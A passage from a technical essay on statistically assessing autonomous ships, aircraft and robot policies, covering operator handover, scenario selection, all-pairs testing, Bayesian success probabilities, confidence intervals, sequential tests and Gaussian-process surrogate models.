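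1. The system detects it and proposes a solution, and the operator approves.
2. The system detects it and proposes a solution, but the operator rejects the proposal and takes over.
3. The system detects it but has no proposal, so the operator takes over.
4. Only the operator detects it.
5. Nobody detects it.

Each of these can serve as a test condition. The fourth is the easiest to misread, because the ship may pass at an acceptable distance even though its own system never detected the hazard. A result obtained with the operator present describes the operator and the system together. To judge the system alone, an assessor has to record whether the operator or the system detected the hazard and which of them acted, then repeat the encounter without the operator.

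The delay before an operator has effective control also matters. A ship at 12 knots covers about 370 metres in a minute, which is most of a 500-metre margin. Tests should therefore include a slow operator and a communication link that drops during the handover. Operators are harder to test than machines, because someone in a simulator expects trouble and may react faster than they would six hours into an uneventful watch. Perez regards the interaction between people and autonomous systems as one of the largest near-term risks, and wants frameworks that can test the machine, the people and their interaction.

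### Where the probabilities come from

For weather, the assessor can use meteorological records for the place and season. The expected conditions also depend on the mission. Perez and colleagues note that an aircraft monitoring bush fires should expect fast, turbulent winds, while one taking aerial photographs would normally fly in light winds.

For faults, they use component reliability. If *T* is the age at which a servo fails, and a mission runs from age *t* to *t* + Δ*t*, the probability of a fault during the mission is

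*P*(*t* < *T* ≤ *t* + Δ*t* | *T* > *t*),

the probability that the servo fails during the mission given that it was working at the start. A servo that fails on average once in 2,000 hours, at a constant rate, has about a 0.1% chance of failing in a two-hour flight. If servos wear out, the same flight is riskier late in their life, and the assessor has to decide how old an aircraft to assess.

The probabilities in the 2012 example are very different. Perez and colleagues gave no wind a probability of 0.0909, a 10-knot wind 0.6364 and a 20-knot wind 0.2727. These equal 1/11, 7/11 and 3/11, so they look like round weights chosen to illustrate the method. They put the chance of a healthy aircraft at 0.7619, of a fault in either aileron at 0.0794 each, and of a fault in either elevator at 0.0397 each. At these rates, a servo would fail on nearly one flight in four, which no operator would tolerate.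 The probabilities of the five fault states, including the healthy one, add up to one, so the example excludes two faults on the same flight. Adding every pair of servo faults would raise the number of states to eleven.

Ship-tracking data can show how often vessels meet on a given route, and at what angles and speeds. Many ships broadcast their position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but small leisure craft often don't carry a transmitter, so AIS data alone will undercount them. The data also show how crews behave towards other crewed ships, and crews may behave differently near a ship with nobody on the bridge.

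Some conditions have no useful records. A new route has no traffic history, and past cyberattacks are a poor guide to future ones because an attacker can wait until the ship is weakest. The assessor can ask experts for a range instead of a single probability and calculate the result at both ends. If even a range would be a guess, it is better to leave the condition out of the average and report the probability of success under that condition separately. This shows a regulator how the ship behaves under attack, for example, without inventing a figure for how often attacks occur. A regulator can also restrict the approval, for instance to daylight, so that the condition doesn't arise.

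Very rare situations have the same problem. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues at DNV suggest in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance* that some may first appear after 10, 100 or even 1,000 years of operation. A fleet of 100 ships running the same software would meet a once-in-100-years situation about once a year.

### Choosing which scenarios to run

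In *Safety Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Hake, Austel and colleagues (2025) ask experts to look for the dangerous cases. The simplest method of assessment is to run the system until it has covered enough distance without an incident, but they reject this for ships because the distance would be prohibitively large, and because a ship spends much of its time on open water or in port, where little can go wrong.

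The experts begin with a basic scenario, such as another vessel overtaking, and an action the ship might take, such as changing course. They then apply keywords like "no", "less" and "too early" to the action. "Less" applied to a course change gives a turn too small to avoid a collision. They go through the ship's components in the same way and trace how a fault in one could lead to the dangerous behaviour.

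One chain of events that Hake and colleagues found begins with a current from astern, which makes the ship move faster over the ground than through the water. The rudder depends on the water flowing past it, but an autopilot that ignores the current overestimates the ship's speed through the water. It then plans a turn the ship cannot make, chooses too little engine power for the rudder to work properly, and fails to get clear of the overtaking vessel. In the test they built from this, a ship travels at 5 knots while another approaches from behind at 10 knots, on course to hit it in six minutes. The overtaking ship turns away, but not far enough.

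Someone browsing traffic records would be unlikely to find this case. But experts can only list hazards they think of, and the list does not include how often each occurs. The method also requires a model of how the ship's functions fit together, so the manufacturer has to disclose more than it would for a purely behavioural test.

Recorded encounters are realistic and include mariners who follow informal local customs instead of the COLREGs. However, they contain few rare events, and a recorded ship cannot respond if the system under test does something the original crew did not. In the simulator that Pedersen and colleagues propose, the other ships can respond because software steers them, and they can obey the rules fully, partly or not at all.

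Researchers often use standard sets of encounters. In 1987 Imazu proposed 22, with up to three ships. Pedersen and colleagues object that the ships' positions and speeds are fixed, although a small change in either can completely alter how a navigation system behaves. Also, in the encounters with several ships, all the ships would collide at the same point and moment, which is unlikely at sea. DNV's set has 55 situations, chosen from past traffic, interviews with experienced navigators, and an analysis of how the rules interact. The set is a first screening, and a system that fails any situation goes back for repair.

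A generator then produces variants by predicting where the ship under test will be in 10 to 20 minutes, placing another ship somewhere in a circle around that point, and calculating backwards to find the other ship's starting position. By default it treats courses within 5 degrees of reciprocal as head-on, whereas Woerner and colleagues' scoring allowed 13 degrees. If a tester used the generator with that scoring and adjusted neither, the generator could label an encounter as a crossing and the scoring could treat it as head-on.

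Another option is to draw conditions at random according to their probabilities. The share of successful runs then estimates the mission success probability directly, but most runs take place in ordinary conditions. With the probabilities in the aircraft example, 1,500 random flights would include about 727 by a healthy aircraft in a 10-knot wind and only about 16 with a right-elevator fault in a 20-knot wind. Perez and colleagues instead ran 100 flights in each of the 15 combinations.

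In *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* (2022), Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues generated traffic situations with Sobol sequences, which spread points more evenly over a range than random numbers do. They then used fixed rules to pick out the hazardous situations, grouped similar ones with an algorithm, and used the riskiest in each group as a test. This method finds hazardous situations with few tests, but the result depends on the rules that define "hazardous". The share of tests passed also does not estimate the success rate in ordinary service, because the method deliberately leaves out easy cases.

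### How quickly the numbers grow

Testing every combination seems the safest choice, but each new factor multiplies the number of conditions. Adding visibility, traffic and the communication link to the aircraft example gives the following totals:

| Factor | Values | Conditions so far | Runs at 100 per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 3 | 3 | 300 |
| Fault state | 5 | 15 | 1,500 |
| Visibility | 3 | 45 | 4,500 |
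| Traffic level | 4 | 180 | 18,000 |
| Communication link | 2 | 360 | 36,000 |

A hardware-in-the-loop simulator has to run at the speed of the real control computer, so 36,000 runs would take 125 days without a break if each took five minutes. Perez and colleagues suggest parallel tests of sections that many missions share, such as climbing, avoiding traffic and landing. This saves time, but a fault that starts in the climb may still be present at the landing, and separate tests would miss it unless someone carried it over to the landing test.

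All-pairs testing reduces the number of conditions much further by requiring only that each value of a factor occur at least once with each value of every other factor. Five fault states and four traffic levels form 20 pairs, and each condition can contain only one of these pairs, so the set needs at least 20 conditions.

Twenty conditions are enough to include every pair of values from different factors at least once. They combine each fault state, numbered *s* = 0 to 4 (healthy, right aileron, left aileron, right elevator, left elevator), with each traffic level, numbered *t* = 0 to 3. The three winds and the three visibilities are numbered from 0 to 2. The wind is the remainder when *s* + *t* is divided by 3, the visibility is the remainder when *s* + 2*t* is divided by 3, and the communication link is cut whenever *s* + *t* is odd. At 100 runs per condition, the total falls to 2,000 runs,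 or about a week.

An all-pairs set can miss combinations of three or more values. The five factors have 367 possible triples of values, and 20 conditions can contain at most 200 of them. The set above, for example, never combines a 20-knot wind, a right-aileron fault and a lost link. The overtaking case from Hake and colleagues also needs several things to coincide, so an all-pairs set could easily miss it. The set above also leaves 340 of the 360 conditions untested, so the assessor needs a way to estimate behaviour in those before averaging over the whole envelope.

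### Why weather and faults are not independent

To average over combinations, the assessor needs the probability of each combination. Perez and colleagues multiply the probability of the weather by the probability of the fault. They state that this assumes the two are independent, so a servo is no more likely to fail in a gale than in a calm. But a servo works harder in turbulence, ice can block an airspeed sensor and reduce visibility at the same time, and a storm can cut the communication link just when the operator is most needed.

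With the figures from the example, assuming independence gives a 6.5% chance that a servo fault and a 20-knot wind occur together. If servos are instead twice as likely to fail in that wind as in the lighter ones, with the same overall fault rate, the chance rises to 10.2%. The example aircraft almost always strayed more than 5 metres sideways from its path under this combination, so assuming independence would make the aircraft look better than it is.

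The fault trees that Hake and colleagues use treat environmental conditions as necessary for a fault to cause harm. A condition can make a given fault more harmful, which a tester can measure by imposing both together, as Perez and colleagues did. It can also make the fault more likely, but these tests cannot measure that because the tester decides when the fault occurs. In the example with the current from astern, the error in the estimated speed exists only because of the current.

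The remedy is to estimate the probability of a fault separately for each kind of weather. This requires maintenance records that note the weather during each fault, and a new type of vessel will have few of them. Without these records, the assessor can at least repeat the calculation for several plausible strengths of the connection between weather and faults.

### What a licence test assumes

Perez's comparison with pilot licensing relies on a sample of scenarios, and for people that sample is small. Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, describe how the US Navy and Marine Corps qualify a helicopter commander. To learn to land on unprepared ground, a candidate completes 17 training events totalling 36 flight hours. The candidate must also have other flight experience, pass an oral board, and earn the commanding officer's trust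 in the candidate's judgement when things do not go as planned.

Seventeen events cannot include every field, rooftop and riverbank. They are enough for a human candidate because someone who has landed safely among trees will also know what a tumbleweed is, without being tested on it. Software may not know this, so the same events may not be enough to assess it.

Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, analysed flights that showed this difference. A UH-1 helicopter used a laser scanner and decision software called TALOS to choose where to land, with a test pilot on board who could take over. It made 33 autonomous landings on six flights at a Marine base in Virginia between December 2017 and January 2018. The testers placed equipment cases on the ground as obstacles and drove a golf cart into the landing zone during approaches.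 The system met all the requirements, and Costello and colleagues judged that it would have passed this stage.

Even so, on the first of these flights the pilot overrode two of the spots the software chose, one too close to a road and the other too close to people on the ground. Both spots met every written requirement. The software stopped searching for a better spot once it had found a permissible one.

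In spring 2018 the helicopter made 15 more flights at Twentynine Palms, a desert base in California, where marines chose the landing zones. On the first flight, only two of the four zones it examined met its criteria, because it treated vegetation as an obstacle. It was programmed to reject ground with objects 11 inches high, and many of these were shrubs or tumbleweeds that a pilot would have dismissed because the rotor's downwash would blow them away. On another flight, marines had marked the landing spot for the pilot with sandbags, as is standard practice, but the software classed them as an obstruction and chose a different place. When marines needed water at a site with a lot of brush, the pilot had to land manually.

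Costello and colleagues count 46 autonomous landings in the desert, though their flight-by-flight figures add up to 47. The column for pilot-aborted landings shows zero throughout because it counts only those aborted for safety and excludes the times the pilot took over to complete the task. Senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders reviewed the results and unanimously agreed that the system did not meet their standard. Costello and colleagues concluded that it lacked a pilot's judgement in conditions its programmers had not anticipated.

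None of the system's decisions would have been unsafe, and its designers had built it as a demonstration with deliberately large margins. A higher limit on obstacles would have let it land among the shrubs, but also among rocks of the same height. To tell them apart, it would have had to recognise what the objects were, which is part of what the officers meant by judgement. The system also landed in conditions that are hard for people, when the rotor had raised so much dust that the test pilot considered it a full "brownout", in which a crew loses sight of the ground. Pedersen and colleagues expect the same of ships, where tasks that are hard for a navigator may be easy for the software, and vice versa. A human examiner's sense of difficulty is therefore an unreliable guide to choosing scenarios for a machine.

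Perez replies that a machine can undergo far more testing than a pilot, especially where simulation runs faster than real time. No pilot could take a test with 36,000 flights. Developers can also repeat the whole test after every change to the software. A repair applies to every copy, whereas each new pilot has to learn the same lesson.

This answers much of the objection, but only for conditions included in the test. An assessor could have run a million landings in a simulator containing equipment cases and golf carts without discovering the trouble with tumbleweeds, which became clear in a single desert flight. An assessor with a limited budget will often learn more from testing in a new kind of place than from another thousand runs in a familiar one.

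## Calculating the probability of acceptable behaviour

After testing, the assessor has a pass or fail for every run on every index, and a weight for every condition. To calculate the probability of mission success from these, Perez and colleagues estimate how likely the system is to succeed under each condition, then average the estimates using the weights. A spreadsheet can do the arithmetic, but it is harder to know how far to trust the result.

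### From test runs to a prediction

Take one index under one condition, such as bank angle in a 10-knot wind with a fault in the right aileron. Let θ be the unknown probability that the aircraft stays within its limit on such a flight. If *N* flights give *R* successes, and no flight influences another, the probability of that sequence of results is

θ^R (1 − θ)^(N − R).

This measures how well each value of θ explains the results. To get a probability for θ itself, the assessor also needs a prior, which is a distribution describing what they believed before the test. Perez and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, because an assessor may know little about a new system. Multiplying the expression above by the prior and rescaling the total to 1 gives the posterior, the distribution of θ after the test:

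p(θ | data) = [(N + 1)! / (R! (N − R)!)] θ^R (1 − θ)^(N − R).

The probability that the next flight succeeds is the average of θ over this distribution. The integral of θ^a (1 − θ)^b from 0 to 1 is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, so with a = R + 1 and b = N − R most of the factorials cancel, leaving

P(next flight succeeds) = (R + 1) / (N + 2).

The same rule gave 4/7 for the coin that landed heads three times in five tosses. It amounts to adding two imaginary flights to the record, one success and one failure. For the aileron fault in a 10-knot wind, the published figure for bank angle is 0.931, or 95/102, which implies 94 successes in 100 flights. The posterior also gives a 95% credible interval for θ of about 0.88 to 0.97.

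Perez and colleagues extend the prediction to any number of future missions. After 100 successes in 100 flights, the next flight succeeds with probability 101/102, or 0.990, and the next 100 flights all succeed with probability 101/201, or about 50%. Raising 101/102 to the hundredth power gives only 37%, which is too low because all the flights share the same unknown θ. If the first 50 go well, θ is probably high and the other 50 are more likely to go well too.

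### The 28-kilogram aircraft

The second stage is a weighted sum over every wind *W* and fault state *F*:

P(success) = Σ P(success | W, F) × P(W) × P(F).

For the surf-monitoring aircraft, Perez and colleagues calculated P(success | W, F) for six indices under 15 conditions. These are their figures for staying within 5 metres of the planned path horizontally, with the weights in brackets and an average added for each wind:

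| Wind | Healthy (0.7619) | Right aileron fault (0.0794) | Left aileron fault (0.0794) | Right elevator fault (0.0397) | Left elevator fault (0.0397) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.0909) | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| 10 knots (0.6364) | 0.845 | 0.803 | 0.794 | 0.705 | 0.784 | 0.830 |
| 20 knots (0.2727) | 0.682 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.524 |

Weighting the last column by the winds gives

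0.0909 × 0.981 + 0.6364 × 0.830 + 0.2727 × 0.524 = 0.760.

The aircraft did better on the other indices, with 0.974 for both bank angle and load factor, 0.981 for angle of attack, 0.982 for airspeed and 0.821 for vertical position.

The 0.76 probability of acceptable behaviour is an average over conditions in which the aircraft performs very differently. It almost never strays in calm air, but almost always does when a servo fails in a 20-knot wind. That combination occurs in 6.5% of missions but accounts for about 27% of failed missions, or six or seven of the 24 expected in every 100 flown. About as many come from healthy aircraft in the same wind. Another seven or eight come from healthy aircraft in the 10-knot wind, which do fairly well but fly nearly half of all missions.

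Perez and colleagues found in the individual simulations that the system took about 12 seconds on average to detect a fault and reconfigure its controls, during which an aircraft flying at 25 metres per second covers 300 metres. They suggested speeding up fault detection before buying more reliable servos. They also thought that the healthy aircraft's trouble in strong wind might come from the controller, or from the airframe reaching its limits on that path. This second problem looks more important from the table, because servos that never failed would raise the result only from 0.76 to 0.81.

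Neither paper checks its published figures against its own formulas. The six weighted sums are correct to within 0.0001, but the highest entry in the table, 0.982, is harder to explain. For 100 flights, the formula should give 0.990 for 100 successes and 0.980 for 99. The lowest entry is 0.018, but 100 failures should give 1/102, or 0.0098. Several entries in between, including 0.931 and 0.892, do fit the formula for 100 flights, so a different number of flights throughout the table cannot explain these discrepancies.

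If the extreme entries represent perfect records and total failures, correcting them leaves horizontal position at 0.760, because the corrections at the two ends nearly cancel. For airspeed, where every entry is 0.982, the correction would cut the predicted chance of failure from 1.8% to 1.0%, so an error of 0.8 percentage points in the success probability nearly doubles the predicted chance of failure.

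### How uncertain the result is

The papers give no interval for the 0.76, but one can be calculated from the table. The posterior for each condition has a variance of m(1 − m)/(N + 3), where *m* is the entry in the table. The variance of the mission success probability is the sum of these variances, each multiplied by the square of its condition's weight, which gives a standard deviation of 0.020. A normal approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.80.

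About three quarters of the variance comes from the healthy aircraft in a 10-knot wind, because that condition has nearly half the total weight but only 100 of the 1,500 simulated flights. Testing rare conditions as thoroughly as common ones gave an interval of 0.04 either side, whereas drawing all the flights at random according to the weights would have given about 0.02.

For a single condition, Perez and colleagues use the interval

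θ* ± 2σ, with σ = √(θ*(1 − θ*)/N),

where θ* is the most probable value of θ, which under a uniform prior is *R*/*N*. This works well in the middle of the range. With 100 flights, the interval is never wider than 0.1 either side. But if all 100 succeed, θ* is 1, σ is zero, and the interval runs from 1 to 1, as though 100 flights had proved that the aircraft cannot fail. The method replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on its peak, and here the peak sits at the very edge of the possible values.

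An exact method finds the lowest success rate that would not make the observed result too surprising. A system with success rate θ passes 100 runs in a row with probability θ^100. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for θ gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/100), or 0.970. The uniform prior gives almost the same bound, 0.05^(1/101), or 0.971. After 100 runs without a failure, a failure rate of nearly 3% is still plausible, and ruling out much lower rates takes far more runs.

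A popular compromise is the Wilson interval, which Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, adopts in a proposed protocol for testing robot hands. It includes every success rate that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed one, using the standard deviation that each candidate rate would itself produce. If p is the observed rate and z = 1.96, the ends are

[p + z²/(2N) ± z √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N).

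The four methods give these two-sided 95% intervals:

| Successes | Two-sigma | Wilson | Exact | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.18 to 0.82 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 to 1 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.69 to 1 | 0.72 to 1 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 100 of 100 | 1 to 1 | 0.963 to 1 | 0.964 to 1 | 0.964 to 1 |

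The exact and Wilson intervals are confidence intervals. If the experiment were repeated many times, the exact 95% interval would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and the Wilson interval would contain it about 95% of the time. The last column shows credible intervals, which give the probability that this particular system's true rate lies within a range, but they depend on the prior. A regulator who distrusts the manufacturer's assumptions may prefer the exact interval. The Bayesian method is more convenient when there are many conditions, because a computer can draw a value of θ from each condition's posterior, take the weighted average, and repeat this thousands of times to get an interval for the whole mission.

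### How much the prior matters

With 100 runs and a middling success rate, the prior makes hardly any difference, but it matters more when every run succeeds. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that favours values near 0 and 1, adds half a success and half a failure, whereas the uniform prior adds one of each. After 100 successes in 100 runs, the Jeffreys prior predicts a failure rate of 0.5% and the uniform prior predicts 1.0%. The predicted risk therefore differs by a factor of two depending on the choice of prior, which the test results cannot justify.

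The prior can also dominate the estimate when the assessor makes only a few runs in each condition. Suppose a system passes five runs in each of 360 conditions, a total of 1,800 runs without a failure. The formula gives 6/7 for every condition, so the weighted average is also 6/7, or 0.86. Few people would predict that such a system will fail one mission in seven. The estimate is this low because an assessor who gives each condition a separate uniform prior assumes that success in a 10-knot wind is no evidence of success in an 11-knot wind.

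An assessor could base the prior on existing evidence, such as the test record of the previous software version. This reduces the number of test runs needed if the versions behave alike, but a new version may have lost an ability the old one had. Anyone using such a prior should also report the result under a uniform prior, so that the regulator can see how much of the confidence comes from the new tests.

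### When the weights are wrong

The interval of 0.72 to 0.80 assumes that the weights are exactly right. Suppose the aircraft moves to a windier coast, where the weight of the 20-knot wind rises from 0.27 to 0.50 and that of the 10-knot wind falls by the same amount. Its horizontal success then drops from 0.76 to about 0.69, which is below the interval. Each 0.10 of weight moved from the 10-knot wind to the 20-knot wind lowers success by about 0.03. More simulated flights would narrow the interval around 0.76 but would not correct an error in the weights.

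Dependence between weather and faults has a smaller effect here. If the servos fail twice as often in the strong wind, as in the earlier case, the result falls only to about 0.74.

The averages for each wind (0.98, 0.83 and 0.52) are therefore worth publishing alongside the total, because a buyer on another coast can then recalculate the total using local weather records, without repeating any tests.

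### Success on every index at once

A regulator may want a single probability that all six indices stay in range on the same flight. Multiplying the six mission success probabilities gives 0.57, but this assumes that breaches of the limits are independent. One gust or failed servo can push several indices out of range together.

Without that assumption, the six figures show only that the probability of acceptable behaviour is between 0.49 and 0.76. The upper bound is the probability for horizontal position, the worst index, because flights cannot succeed on every index more often than they succeed on the worst one. The probability would be 0.76 if every flight that failed on any index also left its path horizontally. It would be 0.49 if no flight failed on more than one index, because the failure probabilities would then add up.

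The probability of meeting both position limits depends on how often the same flights breach both. Multiplying the two indices' mission success probabilities gives 0.62. Multiplying them within each condition and then averaging gives 0.64, because strong wind worsens both. If every flight that strayed vertically also strayed horizontally, the joint probability would be 0.76. Breaches may overlap a good deal, since bank angle and load factor have the same success probability in all 15 conditions in the table, and the two position indices match in ten. Identical totals would be natural if the same flights breached both limits, but different flights could also produce them.

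An assessor who has kept the results for each flight can easily calculate a joint probability for each condition by counting the flights on which every index stayed in range and using that count as R in (R + 1)/(N + 2). Perez and colleagues give the corresponding formula, with joint probabilities for each condition, but no joint result for the aircraft. In a joint figure, a slight departure from the path counts the same as a stall, so the assessor should report it alongside the six separate figures.

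### How robotics researchers count successes

Researchers who train robot arms face the same problem but have far fewer trials, because someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. Abuelsamen reviewed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 that reported experiments on a real robot, 19 did not give the number of trials. Among the papers that gave a number per task or condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15.

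A success rate estimated from ten trials is very uncertain. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which runs ten training trials per method and task, gives Wilson intervals of 0.72 to 1.00 for ten successes and 0.49 to 0.94 for eight. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark that also runs ten trials per task, puts the uncertainty at about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials per task to resolve differences of less than 10 points. Comparing two systems can require more trials. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 requires about 356 trials of each system, for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

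*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is one of the more careful studies of robot policies, the learned software that turns what a robot senses into movements. It tested whether policies first trained on hundreds of tasks do better than policies trained on one. The team ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots, and generally 200 times in simulation. The people running the real trials did not know which policy was in control, and they matched every object's starting position to an overlaid photograph. When the team combined the results across tasks, broadly trained policies given some further training on the task being tested did better than single-task policies.

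The team uses the same uniform prior as Perez and colleagues and plots the whole posterior. The policy trained only on setting a breakfast table failed at that task in all 50 attempts, yet its plotted distribution is centred above zero because the formula gives 1/52, or about 2%, for no successes in 50.

The team prefers these plots to confidence intervals partly because readers tend to assume that overlapping intervals mean no real difference. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) contains a case where that would be a mistake. Its new method lifted the lid off a Petri dish in 20 of 30 attempts, and the best rival did so in 10 of 30. The Wilson intervals, 49 to 81% and 19 to 51%, overlap slightly, but the difference is significant at the usual 5% level when tested directly.

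A regulator should be cautious about treating such success rates as measures of competency. The Toyota team made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to detect. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), which follows the Toyota protocol, pools results across all tasks in a benchmark, with an equal number of trials for each. This is fair for comparing policies, but it gives rare tasks the same weight as common ones. Weighting the aircraft's 15 conditions equally would give 0.64 for horizontal position instead of 0.76.

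The Toyota team also checked its scoring by having a second group of people review about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases. Scoring errors at that rate hardly affect a comparison between policies that succeed half the time, but they could outnumber the real failures in a test of a system that fails once in 100 missions.

### Runs that are not independent

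All these calculations assume that each run is an independent draw from the same conditions, and that assumption can fail. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) ran each of two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements, and got success rates of 72% and 80%. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. We can therefore infer a good deal from each policy's 25 runs about those five arrangements, but much less about a sixth. An interval calculated as if there had been 25 different arrangements would be too narrow.

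Kress-Gazit and colleagues reran one policy from four of its earlier starting arrangements after someone had reorganised the laboratory. The policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier runs from these arrangements, but it failed in all eight new runs. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. Something in the room had evidently changed, and no interval calculated from the first 20 runs could have allowed for that change.

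Letting the results determine when to stop testing can also spoil the calculation. If a developer checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as the new version looks significantly better, lucky streaks will produce more false improvements than the stated error rate allows. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that permits such checks. It divides the allowed risk of a false improvement among the checks, so the total stays within the limit. The tester has to fix the maximum number of trials beforehand but can stop early.

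An early version of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. The test needed only 19 to 23 trials of each version to find the later one better, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. It reached no decision on a smaller difference, in which a policy for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% of 100 trials with few distracting objects and 59% of 100 with more. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming a gap of that size would require a maximum of about 500 trials, roughly ten times what is usual in the field.

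Checking many results at once also raises the chance that some are wrong. Six indices under 15 conditions give 90 estimates, and if each has its own 95% interval, about four or five of the intervals would miss the true value by chance. Snyder and colleagues divide the permitted error among their tests. To claim with a 3% risk of error that one policy outperforms another on all three simulated tasks, they test each task at 1%. An assessor who singles out the aircraft's worst condition should likewise allow for having examined 90 estimates to find it.

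### Using margins instead of pass or fail

Recording how close each flight came to the limit, rather than only whether it passed, can give a more precise estimate of the failure rate from the same number of flights. Suppose the largest bank angles on 100 flights average 40 degrees, with a standard deviation of 5, and the limit is 60 degrees, four standard deviations above the average. If the angles follow a bell curve, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 3 in 100,000, whereas a count of 100 passes can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%. But nearly all of that gain depends on the bell curve holding far beyond any angle the tester has seen. A failed servo may produce a sudden roll unrelated to ordinary variation, so the smaller figure may be badly wrong.

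Averaging robustness scores can also mislead. Kress-Gazit and colleagues scored six policies for pushing a bowl across a table, requiring the end of the arm to stay above a set height whenever it was in contact with the bowl. Runs with contact scored slightly above or below zero. Runs without contact scored about 80, because they met the requirement by default and their margin came from a contact sensor with a much larger numerical range. An average score would therefore have ranked highest the policy that was most likely to miss the bowl.

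For comparing two systems, partial credit can save many trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give each run a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of steps completed. Their test keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of runs, they multiply it by

1 + ξ (new score − old score),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that they adjust from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, this factor is at most 1 on average, so the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is no more than 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop and declare an improvement whenever it does. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a new policy that scored 1 each time while the old one scored 0 would get there in eight pairs.

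Both kinds of test were applied to results from the Toyota study. On five simulated tasks, the full plan called for 2,000 trials, while the best pass-or-fail test used 1,280 and the test with partial credit used 598. On five tasks with real robots, the full plan called for 500 trials, while the best pass-or-fail test used 376 and the test with partial credit used 286. On one of the real tasks, cutting an apple into slices, the pass-or-fail tests could not distinguish the two policies after 50 trials of each, but the test with partial credit distinguished them after 29.

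Partial credit, however, measures how much of a task a robot completes, rather than how often it completes the whole task. In a trial of pancake-flipping robots by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 runs, but it completed the whole task, which included serving the pancake, in only four. Its developers would learn from the high partial score that most of the task already works and that they should concentrate on getting the pancake onto the plate. A customer would care about how often the robot completed the whole task.

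## Estimating behaviour in conditions that were not tested

Perez and colleagues flew their simulated aircraft in winds of 0, 10 and 20 knots, but real wind can take any value in between. With a fault in the right aileron, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of its path horizontally with probability 0.80 in the 10-knot wind and 0.02 in the 20-knot wind, so the probability must fall somewhere between those speeds. Suppose the fall is abrupt and the wind is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20 knots. The average probability over that range is then about 0.10 if the fall comes at 11 knots and about 0.72 if it comes at 19 knots. The 200 flights at 10 and 20 knots fit both cases equally well.

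Each test covers a single point in the range of conditions, but the assessor wants to make a claim about the whole range. More tests would help, but the assessor would still have to assume that similar conditions give similar results. A surrogate model is a statistical model that quantifies this assumption and uses it to predict the results of tests nobody has run. It takes little computation to run.

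### Predicting a score between two tests

The most common surrogate model for this purpose is a Gaussian process. For each untested condition, it predicts a score with an error band that widens with distance from the tested conditions.

Take an unmanned ship that has to stay more than 500 metres from a ship crossing its path. The assessor varies only the crossing ship's speed, from 5 to 25 knots, and the robustness score is the closest approach minus 500 metres. Before any test, the assessor expects a score of about +100 at every speed, with a standard deviation of 100. The assessor also has to say how closely the scores at two speeds are related. A standard choice makes the correlation between them

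ρ = exp(−*d*²/(2ℓ²)),

where *d* is the difference in speed and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the relation fades. With ℓ = 5 knots, scores 1 knot apart have a correlation of 0.98, scores 5 knots apart 0.61, and scores 15 knots apart only 0.01. This formula is called the kernel.

Suppose the first test, at 10 knots, scores +160, which is 60 better than expected. The prediction at another speed is 100 + 60ρ, with a standard deviation of 100√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between scores at the two speeds. At 11 knots this gives 159 with a standard deviation of 20, and at 15 knots it gives 136 with a standard deviation of 80. At 25 knots the prediction and its standard deviation are almost the same as before the test.

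With several tests, the same calculation uses matrices. If **K** holds the covariances between the tests, **k** those between the new condition and each test, **y** the scores, *m* the expected score and *s* its standard deviation, then

prediction = *m* + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**y** − *m*),

variance = *s*² − **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**k**.

A second test at 20 knots scores +60. The two tests together give the following predictions:

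| Crossing ship's speed | Predicted score | 95% band | Chance of a score below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 knots | 140 | −15 to 295 | 4% |
| 10 knots (tested) | 160 | none | 0 |
| 15 knots | 111 | −6 to 227 | 3% |
| 20 knots (tested) | 60 | none | 0 |
| 25 knots | 71 | −84 to 226 | 18% |

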